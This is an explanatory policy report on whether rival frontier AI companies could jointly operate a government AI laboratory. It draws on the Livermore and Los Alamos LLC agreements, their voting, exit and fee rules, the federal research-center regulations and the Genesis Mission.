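# Consortia of rival AI companies as operators of a government AI laboratory

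## Contractor-run national laboratories and the proposals for a public AI laboratory

The federal government owns most US national laboratories but contracts with universities, nonprofit institutes or industrial firms to run them. The laboratories design nuclear weapons, operate supercomputers and particle accelerators, and do research in energy, materials and biology. At some sites, several organizations have formed a limited liability company solely to hold and perform the laboratory contract. One such company runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its members are the University of California and the firms Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum, according to the laboratory's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC* (2026).

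Several writers and agencies have proposed a public laboratory, or something like one, for artificial intelligence. It would need an operator, and many of the people with the relevant skills work at a few frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which train the most capable general AI models. These competitors could in principle form a joint company to run the laboratory, as the members at Livermore did. No such company runs an AI laboratory today, so the evidence for judging the idea has to come from existing laboratories and from joint ventures between competitors in other industries.

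### Who owns what, and who pays

At a "government-owned, contractor-operated" site, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private contractor employs the staff. The contractor runs the laboratory for a major program of a government agency under a management and operating contract. The agency repays the contractor's allowable costs, roughly those that are reasonable and attributable to the work. The relationship is closer and lasts longer than in ordinary procurement. The agency sets the research goals and the rules on security, safety and spending, and leaves daily management to the contractor.

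Bill Eklund, a lawyer for the University of California, and John Oakley, who chaired its Academic Council, wrote *An Introductory Guide to UC’s Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC* (2007) for the university's faculty. They explain that the joint companies that took over Los Alamos and Livermore had little or no capital and no significant staff or expertise beyond the people already working at the laboratories. The government awarded the contracts entirely on the skills and commitments of the companies' members, and it wrote into the contracts how the members must support and oversee the work.

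The operator pays wages and suppliers from a special bank account, and the bank draws on federal funds as the payments clear, so the members do not have to finance a laboratory that spends billions of dollars a year. At most laboratories the operator's books also feed directly into the government's accounts. Beyond repaying costs, the government pays the operator a fee, which depends on graded performance at most laboratories and is partly fixed at some.

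The grading follows a yearly cycle. At Livermore, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, does the grading. It first agrees a plan with the operator that sets goals and criteria, then writes an assessment against them after the year ends. Its *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), dated December 12, covers the twelve months to the end of September. The goals can change during the year, as when a revision to the NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* added key outcomes for the second half of the period. That flexibility would matter for AI because a goal set in October may be out of date by spring.

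When an operator loses the contract, the site and equipment stay, the research programs continue, and most of the staff move to the new employer. The operating company's owners change, and the top managers may too. By Eklund and Oakley's count, about 18,000 former University of California employees chose to remain at Los Alamos and Livermore when the joint companies took over. At an AI laboratory, the same practice would keep the buildings, the chips and most of the researchers in place. The contract would have to specify who keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model.

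### The ban on competing with private firms

Many of these sites are also federally funded research and development centers, a legal status that concerns the institution's purpose rather than how the government pays for it. A US agency sponsors such a center to meet a long-term research or development need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, a center has access to government and supplier data beyond what a normal contractor sees, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In return, it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The government does not intend a center to use its privileged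 information or facilities to compete with the private sector.

*FAR Overhaul*, the government's newer model text for the same part of the rulebook, turns that statement of intent into a prohibition, under which centers "must not" use their privileged access to compete. According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), agencies have been applying the rewritten regulation through deviations from the old one while formal rulemaking continued in 2026.

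Each center's sponsoring agreement must bar the center from competing for federal contracts, other than contracts to run such a center. The model text exempts the center's parent organizations in their other business, so OpenAI or Google could own part of the operator and still sell models to federal agencies. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest would still apply. An AI laboratory's staff might see confidential data from chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers outside the consortium, while the laboratory's owners competed with those firms. By comparison, an engineering company that manages a weapons laboratory has far less use for the confidential data it sees.

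The regulation allows a university or consortium of universities, a nonprofit organization, or an industrial firm to run a center, provided that the center is autonomous or a separate unit of its parent. It mentions consortia of universities but not of firms, though this has not prevented three firms from being members of the organization that operates Livermore, which is such a center.

To create a new center under the model text, the sponsor must verify that existing sources cannot effectively meet the need, publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action, show that the government has the expertise to judge the work, and obtain the approval of the agency's head. The sponsoring agreement lasts at most five years but can be renewed after a review. The condition about existing sources would be awkward for a laboratory meant to train frontier models, because its member companies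 would be the existing sources. The sponsor would have to argue that it needs something the companies do not supply separately, such as models for classified use or research that no company has a commercial reason to do.

### How several organizations came to run one laboratory

In 2003 Congress required competitive bidding for the contracts to manage the Los Alamos, Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley, Argonne and Ames laboratories. The University of California had managed the first three since they were founded, some 50 to 65 years earlier. It bid for Berkeley and won on terms close to the old ones. For the two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, it formed companies with Bechtel, BWXT and Washington Group International, which took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007.

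Eklund and Oakley give two reasons for the new form. The National Nuclear Security Administration required every bidder to be a separate legal entity dedicated exclusively to the contract, and the university wanted partners with expertise in security, safety, business services, project management and running nuclear facilities. The members therefore brought different expertise, and they wrote a detailed agreement about votes and appointments to keep the partnership together.

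Joint companies are now common, but Livermore's combination of a university with several firms is not typical. The table shows a selection from the Department of Energy's July 2026 list, *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*.

| Site | Operator | Members | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | One industrial firm |
| Argonne | UChicago Argonne | University of Chicago | One university |
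| Idaho | Battelle Energy Alliance | Battelle Memorial Institute | One nonprofit |
| Oak Ridge | UT-Battelle | University of Tennessee, Battelle | University and nonprofit |
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | Nonprofit and two universities |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | University of California, Bechtel, BWXT, Amentum | University and three firms |
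| Pantex (weapons plant) | PanTeXas Deterrence | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System | University system and three firms |
| Y-12 (weapons plant) | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | Four firms |

Later announcements have changed some end dates but none of the operators in the table. Argonne's contract was due to end in September 2026, but the Department of Energy renewed it for five years from October 1, according to the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The July list also gives September 2026 for Livermore, but the Department's *National Nuclear Security Administration System Management and Operating Contracts* records a formal extension. Honeywell's subsidiary may now operate Sandia until April 2037, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10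 Years*.

Sixteen laboratories are both contractor-operated in this way and federally funded research and development centers. Nine of them have operators with a single parent organization. Only the operators of Sandia and Livermore have commercial firms among their owners, and only Livermore's has more than one. Teams of firms are much more common at the weapons plants and cleanup sites, where the work is production, construction and waste handling. There is therefore little precedent for several companies jointly running a research laboratory, whether or not they are rivals.

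Engineering contractors compete for contracts to manage sites, and they form and re-form teams with their rivals. Fluor runs the Naval Nuclear Laboratory alone, shares Pantex with BWXT, and works with both BWXT and Amentum on the waste tanks at Hanford in Washington State. These firms do not sell nuclear weapons science to the public, so a discovery at Livermore does not give Bechtel an advantage over Amentum with customers. A better way to train a model, however, would give an AI company that kind of advantage over its rivals.

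### What the AI proposals ask of the companies

The plan with the most institutional detail is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It calls on the Department of Commerce to sponsor a new federally funded research and development center. Its researchers would develop ways to measure and evaluate AI models, support technical standards, look for security weaknesses in American and foreign models, and advise on export controls. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense research center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

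Pay is a large part of the argument for using a contractor. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum pay of the great majority of government employees, and senior researchers five times as much or more. A contractor can avoid federal hiring rules and offer better terms, as well as freedom to publish, which the Federation expects to attract people who would never join the civil service. However, these centers are slow to set up, and the most recent took about a year and a half.

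The Federation says only that Commerce must identify an appropriate organization to operate the center. In its proposal, AI companies would help write standards and would develop the models being tested, but the center should be independent of commercial interests. A joint company of AI developers would fit this design badly, since its members would be testing their own and their competitors' products.

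Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two firms may prove valuable to the public but unprofitable for shareholders, because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. They say the government should take over the firms if investors abandon them, and split each in two. The part that invents would be publicly managed, on the model of the national laboratories, while the part that runs the computers would become a regulated utility with local or regional owners.

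The analogy is loose because Schneier and Sanders speak of turning the companies into government agencies and bringing pay into line with the civil service, whereas the staff of a contractor-operated laboratory are not civil servants. Their plan would therefore give up the hiring advantage on which the Federation relies. It would also end private ownership of the companies, leaving no rivals to form a consortium.

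Other writers discuss a government-led project to develop frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building the most powerful systems, possibly through a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is mainly about how to protect such a project from spies and saboteurs and who would control it. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, considered whether the West should merge its efforts into one project and leaned against it, largely because a single project would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner's joint venture comes closest to a consortium of rivals, but he mentions it only briefly in his forecast and does not explain who would own it, vote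 in it or hold its secrets.

The Department of Energy has gone furthest in practice. In November 2025 it asked the public how to structure a public-private consortium that would use scientific data from the national laboratories to train "self-improving" AI models (CDO Magazine, *US Energy Department Plans Major Public-Private Consortium to Build “Self-Improving” AI Models*, 2025). It invited responses from AI developers who wanted to use its data or expertise and from organizations of any size willing to help build models. The same month, a presidential order created the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, supercomputers and, later, quantum computers.

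The Department of Energy then launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026, as a hub that helps members find partners and apply for funding, according to its *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). Members lead working groups on AI models, data, computing and robotics, but they do not run the consortium. TechWerx, an intermediary that the nonprofit institute RTI International operates for the Department, administers it. RTI International (2026) describes its own role as providing "structured partnerships between members and stakeholders". The parties to each funded project settle the ownership of inventions in a separate agreement, under the Department's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*. Project teams usually keep what they invent and the government receives rights to use it, according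 to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

The rival companies joined on these terms. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, were among the companies that had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. By then the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects in the program's first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The consortium grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 by November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and industry's commitments reached $2.5 billion.

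Federal money is less certain. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but Congress had not passed the program's fiscal 2027 budget when FedScoop interviewed its director, Darío Gil. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion for the Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Gil said funding limited what the program could do.

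Genesis is good evidence that competing AI companies will support the same public program, but weak evidence that they would run a laboratory together. Their reported contributions are computing, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of a model. The companies already sell all of these, and can supply them without showing one another the unpublished techniques, data recipes and experimental results they use to build models. None of the proposals described here specifies a joint company of rival AI developers as the operator of a public laboratory, so the idea remains an extrapolation from Livermore and similarly run laboratories.

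### Training models, testing them or running computers

How much the rivalry would matter depends on the work. If the joint company trained frontier models, it would need the members' best researchers and at least some of their training methods, the things each company most wants to keep from the others. The ban on competing with private firms would also constrain this work, because a model built with privileged access and then released for general use could displace the products of companies outside the consortium. Even so, the case for involving several developers is strongest for frontier training, because they have the rarest skills it requires.

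A laboratory that tested and secured models would need less from its members. The Federation notes that evaluating models others have already trained takes some millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, whereas building an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions. The members could lend security specialists and provide access to their models without sharing their training methods. Keeping the laboratory independent would be harder, because a finding that one company's model is unsafe could help the other owners, and a lenient finding could help all of them.

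Running shared computers requires the least trust among model developers. National laboratories already do this. Argonne deployed Aurora, one of the fastest supercomputers in the world, in 2025, and its shared facilities support nearly 8,000 researchers a year from universities, industry and government. An operator has to buy and maintain the machines, allocate computing time and keep each user's data separate. Universities and nonprofit institutes have shown that they can do this, so the government would have little reason to give the work to a consortium of AI companies, although it might well want their advice on the design.

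A joint operator would therefore be most useful for training frontier models, but that is also where its members have the most to lose by cooperating. Existing consortia mostly combine organizations with different skills, so it is unclear whether the same form of company would work for AI companies that all have the same skill.

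## The joint company: who owns it, who votes and how a member leaves

Lawrence Livermore National Security's *Limited Liability Company Agreement* set the rules for ownership, voting and exit at Livermore's operator. It took effect in September 2006 between the University of California, Bechtel, BWXT and Washington Group International, and the university's Academic Senate posted it online with three later amendments. The same four members had made a nearly identical agreement 14 months earlier, Los Alamos National Security's *Limited Liability Company Agreement*. Amentum has since replaced Washington Group at Livermore, and a different company now runs Los Alamos, but the Livermore board of 2025 still matched the main voting rules of 2006.

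These agreements bind the members to one another. The management and operating contract is a separate agreement between the joint company and the government, and the members cannot change it on their own.

### One purpose and different skills

Section 3.1 limits the company to managing and operating the laboratory unless its members agree otherwise in writing. The company lasts as long as the government contract, plus up to 50 years to settle leftover claims. Members may pursue other business, provided they keep each other's confidences, and need not share the earnings with one another. Rival AI developers would probably want both the limit on the company and the freedom for its members, so that they could go on selling their own models and the joint company could not start selling its own without every owner's agreement.

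These agreements set capital, profits and votes separately. The university and Bechtel each supplied half of Livermore's starting capital, while BWXT and Washington Group supplied none. All four share the profits, but neither the profit shares nor the votes are proportional to capital. An AI consortium could do the same, for example by paying a member part of the fee without giving it a vote.

Section 3.4.3 divides the work by expertise. The university provides the scientific leaders and most of the staff for the research programs. Bechtel provides leaders for operations, business and project management, including procurement, finance, information technology and personnel. BWXT and Washington Group provide people who can run nuclear and other hazardous facilities and keep them secure. Each member must make highly qualified people available to join the company's staff, and the company can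 also borrow specialists from the members temporarily.

This division keeps the members from competing for the same work, since Bechtel can justify its place without being better than the university at physics. Three frontier AI companies could also split the work, with one running the computers, another securing them and a third training the model. However, each would think it could do all three jobs. The company training the model would learn the most, and the others would be helping a competitor get ahead of them.

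### Six votes and a chair who breaks ties

Livermore's board has up to 16 seats, but only the six governors on its executive committee vote. The university appoints three of them, including the chair, and Bechtel appoints the other three, including the vice chair. One of Bechtel's three must be a joint nominee of BWXT and Washington Group who is reasonably acceptable to Bechtel. If the two smaller firms cannot agree on a nominee, or the nominee does not get authority to vote in time, that vote counts as an abstention.

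In 2025 the university still held three votes, Bechtel two and Amentum one, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's published list of governors. BWXT's representative sat on the board but outside the voting committee. BWXT and Amentum compete for other government work, so this is a small precedent for rivals sharing a seat, although the seat carries only one of the six votes.

The other governors serve as advisers. The agreement provides for five independent governors: two with expertise in national defense, two in management and operations, and one in science and technology. They may not be employees or officers of the members, and they cannot outvote the owners. The executive committee appoints them and sets their terms. According to Eklund and Oakley, the independent governors were initially paid $50,000 a year. The university and Bechtel may each add two advisory governors,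 and the nonprofit Battelle, a subcontractor at Livermore, may nominate one. Los Alamos had no Battelle governor, so its board had 15 seats.

Most decisions need only a simple majority of the governors present, and the chair breaks ties. The university can therefore win any ordinary vote on which its three governors agree. Bechtel's main protection is the quorum. A meeting needs at least four of the six governors, in person or by proxy, including at least one appointee from each side, so Bechtel could block a vote by keeping all its appointees away. The chair must also give ten business days' notice of what the committee will vote on, and all six governors must consent to any later addition.

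Governors may work for the members that appoint them. Directors of an ordinary company owe it a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put its interests first. Section 2.11 relieves governors of liability for breaching that duty if they acted in good faith, relying on the agreement and the terms of their appointment. At an AI laboratory with the same clause, a governor employed by OpenAI could probably vote for OpenAI's preferred plan without much legal risk.

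The right to choose managers may matter more than the votes, because the board leaves most operational decisions to the laboratory's director, according to Eklund and Oakley. The university nominates the director, the laboratory's lawyer and the heads of the science programs. Bechtel nominates the deputy director and the heads of business and operations, and the two smaller firms nominate managers for the nuclear facilities. The chair and vice chair must both consent to every senior appointment. When a director's post falls vacant, the university-appointed chair and the university's president choose a committee to advise the chair. Under the University of California Regents' *Regents Policy 7104*, the committee includes a laboratory employee and a member of the faculty senate.

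Either the chair or the vice chair can require a senior manager's removal, but the written reasons must concern the person's management performance, not their scientific views. If the other of the two objects, the manager gets a reasonable time to improve. Rival AI companies would have good reason to copy this rule, because it would give some protection to a director who judged one member's approach to training better than another's.

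### What needs everyone's agreement

The table shows who must agree to the main kinds of decision at Livermore.

| Who must agree | Decisions |
|---|---|
| All the members | Amending the agreement, changing the company's purpose, admitting a member or letting one withdraw, accepting a fundamental change to the government contract, merging or dissolving the company |
| The university and Bechtel | Calling for more capital, taking loans from either of them |
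| Every governor who votes | Paying out profits, political contributions and lobbying, gifts, lawsuits against the government, bonuses and other costs that the government will not repay, the plan for the members' oversight of the laboratory |
| The chair and vice chair | Appointing senior managers |
| A majority, with the chair breaking ties | Everything else, including buying property, choosing auditors, and contracts on which a member earns a profit |

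The unanimity requirement mostly protects the members' money and reputations. A university might not want its name on a lobbying campaign, and a contractor with many federal customers might not want to sue one of them. Starting or settling a lawsuit requires a unanimous vote, as does protesting the award of the contract to another bidder, but routine litigation whose cost the government repays does not.

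Only governors who take part and do not abstain count toward unanimity. A governor who wants to stop a payout or a lawsuit must therefore vote against it, either by attending or by sending a proxy or written instructions.

Contracts with members would cause more trouble at an AI laboratory than at Livermore. The voting rules do not require a member's governors to abstain when the company decides whether to buy from that member. Google both trains models and rents out computing, so it could vote on a proposal to rent its own machines, and with one ally it could outvote a third company. At Los Alamos the majority rule covered any agreement with a member, whether or not the member made a profit on it.

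### From an impasse to arbitration

If the committee must vote unanimously to settle a lawsuit with the government and one governor votes no, any member can have the chief executive of its ultimate parent company refer the matter to the chair and vice chair. Those two may order the committee to go ahead despite the objection if they judge, reasonably and in good faith, that the company's interests cannot wait for the dispute to end.

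If the chair and vice chair disagree with each other, or the dissenting governor still objects, that governor can refer the dispute to the chief executives of Bechtel Corporation, BWXT and Washington Group and the chair of the university's Board of Regents. If these four cannot all agree, the members must accept binding arbitration, normally under the procedures of the American Arbitration Association, and a court can enforce the award. Disputes over senior appointments go first to Bechtel's chief executive and the chair of the regents. After 30 days without a settlement, either side can start the general procedure.

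The governor nominated by the smaller firms, BWXT and Washington Group, therefore has only a limited veto on the executive committee. The university and Bechtel, acting together, can override it, at least until an arbitrator rules. In a company of three rivals, the chair and vice chair would come from two of them, and those two could override the third in the same way.

The override does not apply to decisions reserved for the members, such as amending the agreement. If one member refuses to approve such a decision, another could try to take the refusal to arbitration. But the agreement gives each member sole discretion over whether to consent to admissions, withdrawals and sales of a membership, so an arbitrator would have little ground for ordering a member to agree to one.

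### Leaving the company

A member needs the written consent of all the others to resign, and they can refuse for any reason. It also needs their consent to sell its membership. The joint company is tied to the laboratory too. Eklund and Oakley note that the university could once give up its laboratory contracts on 12 months' notice, later 18, but that only the government can end the newer contracts early. The initial term was seven years, and the government alone could decide to extend it to a total of up to 20. On those terms, a frontier AI company that joined in 2027 could still be bound in 2047.

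The rules are strict because the government chose the joint company for its members' skills and wants those skills to remain available. But 20 years is longer than the AI industry's current methods have existed. An AI company would probably ask for a right to leave at fixed dates, and the government would then have to decide how to replace the researchers and methods that the company took with it.

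A member can also lose its place or its rights against its will:

- **Debarment.** If the government bars a member from federal contracts, the others treat it as having withdrawn with their consent. A suspension or a notice of proposed debarment has the same effect if it would prevent the award or extension of the laboratory contract.
- **Bankruptcy.** The company has the right, but no duty, to buy out a bankrupt member. It has 120 days from learning of the bankruptcy to give notice.
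- **Default.** If all the other members agree that one has seriously breached the agreement, the company declares it in default. Unless it puts matters right within 30 days, it loses its future profits and almost all its votes, keeping only a say over amendments to the agreement. It remains liable for its share of losses.
- **Change of control.** A member may lose its place if someone else comes to own it.

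A departing member receives the balance of its capital account, which tracks what it has put in, earned and taken out. It receives no premium for the value of the contract. Its governors leave the board at once, and the company continues without it.

In a company of three rivals, the rule on members in default would let two members take away the third's votes, subject to arbitration. They might allege that it had failed to send highly qualified people, a duty the agreement imposes but that is hard to measure. If they succeeded, or if the third company left for another reason, the remaining members would have two votes each and neither would have a majority when they disagreed.

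### When a member merges or goes public

The Livermore agreement has different change-of-control rules for different members. Bechtel must stay privately held, and the Bechtel family and the company's senior managers must own and control it, directly or indirectly. If that changes, the university may treat Bechtel as having withdrawn. Bechtel has a similar right if the university's Board of Regents loses control of the university.

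For BWXT and Washington Group, the main trigger is transferring a substantial part of the firm's stock or assets to an "unrelated third party" without the consent of Bechtel and the university. Bechtel and the university may jointly refuse consent on reasonable grounds. Bechtel may also refuse alone, without giving grounds. If it does, the firm or its new owner loses its say in management but keeps its full share of profits until 15 years after the contract award, and half that share for the next five years, as long as it also bears its share of losses.

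Washington Group's place in the joint company soon passed to other firms. In August 2007, weeks before the joint company took over at Livermore, Eklund and Oakley wrote that URS Corporation, a design engineering firm, was acquiring Washington Group. An archived page from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists URS's Washington Division on the management team. The laboratory's annual reports show that the engineering firm AECOM held the place by 2019 and Amentum by 2021. The other members evidently consented to these changes or chose not to enforce the clause. They had little reason to object, since the new owners also sold engineering and site management and did not compete with the university's science.

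Changes of ownership at AI companies would be harder to accept. xAI, which develops the Grok models, has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, as the International Business Times UK reported in November. Under the rule for BWXT, the members would have to argue about whether SpaceX was an unrelated party, because Elon Musk led both companies and the agreement does not define "unrelated". Even Bechtel's stricter rule might not apply, because it permits indirect control by the same people. A partner could become part of a large space and defense contractor without the other members having any say.

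In November 2026 Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the form a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. If Anthropic had joined on Bechtel's terms, a listing would let another member expel it for raising money in an ordinary way. On BWXT's terms, a listing would probably not trigger the rule, because the company would be selling to many investors, and some or all of the shares would be newly issued rather than sold by existing holders. Washington Group had publicly traded shares when it helped to found the Livermore company. The BWXT rule would be more useful if a single buyer later acquired a large block of Anthropic's stock.

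Rivals should worry most about a merger between two members. The agreement uses "third party" elsewhere for outsiders seeking to join, so it is doubtful whether a fellow member counts as one. If three members had two votes each and one bought another, it would control four of the six votes. At Livermore this risk is small, since a merger of the two minor firms would still leave them with one vote. An AI consortium would need an explicit rule, for example that a merged member keeps only the votes of one company.

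### Three rivals and one training run

Three members hold equal power on the board of Triad, which now operates Los Alamos. Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California own Triad in equal shares, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Staff told the University of California Regents (2018) that each partner would have two voting seats. The regents also heard that Triad would be a nonprofit "free from commercial interests" and that its members shared a common purpose (University of California Regents minutes). Six for-profit companies are part of the team but do not own any of Triad (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Team Triad*).

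Suppose that three AI companies, A, B and C, copied this board. The laboratory has enough computing for one large training run, and each company proposes its own model design. The laboratory's staff would become expert in the chosen design, and the company that proposed it would learn, at someone else's expense, how it performs at that scale.

Under majority rule, a design needs four of the six votes. If each company votes for its own, every design gets two and none passes, so two companies must combine against the third. They may do so for reasons other than the design's merits. A and B might agree to train A's design this year and B's next year, leaving C to contribute staff to two projects that strengthen its competitors.

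There may also be no stable majority. Suppose the companies rank the designs as follows.

| Company | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A's design | B's design | C's design |
| B | B's design | C's design | A's design |
| C | C's design | A's design | B's design |

In a vote between A's design and B's, companies A and C prefer A's, which wins by four votes to two. By the same margin, B's design beats C's, and C's beats A's. Whichever design the board chooses, four of the six votes would favor replacing it with another. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it.

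In a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the companies vote honestly, A can win by having the board choose between B's and C's designs first and then compare the winner, B's, with A's. If the companies look ahead and vote strategically, that order no longer works for A, but A can win by having the board choose between A's and C's designs first and then compare the winner with B's. Company C would support A's design in the first vote because C's own design would otherwise go on to lose to B's, which C likes least.

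The chair would therefore have more power than just a tie-breaking vote. At Livermore the chair calls the meetings and, after consulting the vice chair, normally approves the items for a vote. A chair from company A could arrange the votes to suit A, and would also break the tie if C abstained and the other two split. As A's competitors, B and C would have little reason to accept an A executive as chair, although at Los Alamos, Battelle and Texas A&M accepted a University of California regent as Triad's first chair. Jay Sures, the regent who chaired Livermore's board in 2025, has since taken the same post at Triad, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Triad announces Jay Sures as new chair of the board*.

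Requiring unanimity would protect C from the other two, but it would let any company stop the training run. Bargaining would then favor whichever company lost least from delay, most likely the one whose own commercial training was going best. The members might settle on a mixture of the three designs that none of their engineers would have chosen. They could instead go to arbitration, but an arbitrator is better suited to interpreting a contract than to choosing a model design, and models lose much of their value within months, so the members could not wait long for a ruling.

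The choice might never reach the board, since the agency sets the research goals and the director runs daily operations. If so, the companies would compete over who became director. Livermore avoids this problem by letting the university nominate the director and Bechtel the deputy, which makes sense when one member provides the science and the other the management. Three companies that each considered itself the best at science would have no such obvious way to divide the posts.

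### Partners that already compete

Livermore's industrial members were competitors too, so it might seem to have answered these worries already. Bechtel, BWXT and Washington Group all held other contracts with the Department of Energy in 2007. BWXT and Washington Group also jointly owned Washington BWXT Operating Services, which signed the agreement that brought both firms into Bechtel's team for the Los Alamos bid.

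The best evidence for this view comes from 2018, when the government sought a new operator for Los Alamos. The University of California and Bechtel were the leading partners in the outgoing company, as Exchange Monitor reported, but they bid against each other for the new contract. The university bid with Battelle and Texas A&M, and Bechtel bid with Purdue University. The university's team won, according to The Texas Tribune's *Lucrative Los Alamos National Lab contract awarded to team that includes Texas* (2018). While competing for Los Alamos, both remained members of the company that runs Livermore, and both still had seats on its board in 2025.

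That kind of competition puts less strain on a partnership than competition between AI developers would. Contests to run a laboratory are many years apart, the government picks the winner, and the losing team goes back to its other work. Between contests, the partners at Livermore all benefit from a good grade for the laboratory, which also helps each of them in later bids. Their board seldom has to choose one member's product over another's, because the members supply different services.

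The engineering partnerships show that rivals can agree on votes, appointments and exit, and keep to the agreement for nearly two decades. But those rivals did not have to share control of the technology they competed on. Members of an AI laboratory would, and a decision about what to train could help one member's sales and hurt another's within the year.

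## Fees, liability and the record at Los Alamos

The members' financial return from running a laboratory is the fee minus the few costs the government refuses to reimburse. In a bad year they can lose most of that fee, and the government can also call on guarantees they have signed.

### How the government pays the operator

Around 2011, 30 percent of the fee at Livermore was fixed and 70 percent depended on yearly grades, the federal site manager told the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013). At Los Alamos the two parts are now almost equal. In the year to September 2024, Triad, the nonprofit operator, earned its whole fixed fee of $25.1 million and $25.4 million of a possible $27.8 million in graded fee, for a total of $50.4 million (Robbins, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award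 Fee Determination*, 2024).

Good performance can also extend a contract. The NNSA could add years to the first joint companies' contracts at Los Alamos and Livermore if their work stayed outstanding. Each added year brings another year's fee, so losing a year can cost the members more than a grade of zero, which would normally leave the fixed part of the fee intact.

The table shows what Triad's graded fee depended on in the year to September 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

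| Goal | Fee at stake | Rating | Share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $10.0 million | Very Good | 90% |
| Global nuclear security | $2.8 million | Excellent | 93% |
| Science and technology | $2.8 million | Excellent | 98% |
| Safety, security and business operations | $4.3 million | Very Good | 85% |
| Construction and infrastructure | $4.3 million | Good | 75% |
| Leadership | $4.3 million | Excellent | 93% |

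Science and technology accounted for a tenth of the graded fee, so if Triad had failed completely at science, it would have lost $2.8 million on a contract worth about $2.5 billion a year. The National Research Council had found that the earlier contracts typically tied 10 percent or less of the performance fee to the quality of science and engineering. An agency that wanted an AI laboratory mainly for its research would have to tie much more of the fee to research.

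The grades also vary little. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* gives percentages for seven of the NNSA's operators, all between 89 and 92. For Triad, three points were worth about $850,000. In an ordinary year an operator can expect roughly nine-tenths of its graded fee, so the grading matters mainly when something has gone badly wrong.

### Dividing $45 million

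Suppose that Livermore's joint company makes $45 million in a year, after paying the costs that the government does not repay. That is close to the $46.6 million fee that Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, by a group that campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, gives for 2025. Under the original agreement, the subcontractor Battelle first receives 5 percent, or $2.25 million. The members divide the remaining $42.75 million by fixed percentages:

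- Bechtel receives 42.456 percent, about $18.2 million.
- The University of California receives 36.316 percent, about $15.5 million.
- Washington Group (whose place Amentum now holds) and BWXT receive 10.614 percent each, about $4.5 million apiece.

Bechtel and the university put in equal capital, but Bechtel earns more and the university's chair breaks ties on the board. In effect, the university accepted less money in exchange for more control. Rival AI companies could make the same trade, but the sums would be too small to persuade many of them.

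Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If three AI companies shared the $45 million fee equally, each would get $15 million a year, which is about two hours of Anthropic's revenue at that rate. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and $15 million would have covered less than 3 percent of it. Even a fee ten times larger would be less than 1 percent of the company's annual revenue.

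A member might not keep its $15 million. Under the Livermore agreement, a member must normally cover any pay for its assigned staff, including bonuses, above what the government will reimburse, unless the board's executive committee votes unanimously to share the cost. If an AI company lent ten researchers who each earned $2 million above the limit, it would owe $20 million and lose money on the arrangement.

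The fee matters more to a university. Exchange Monitor reported that the University of California expected about $22.5 million from Livermore and Los Alamos together in 2019, around a quarter of the fees available at the two laboratories. It planned to spend $10 million on research grants for teams of its own faculty, graduate students and laboratory scientists. The rest would help pay for overseeing the laboratories and for future buildings where university and laboratory staff could work together.

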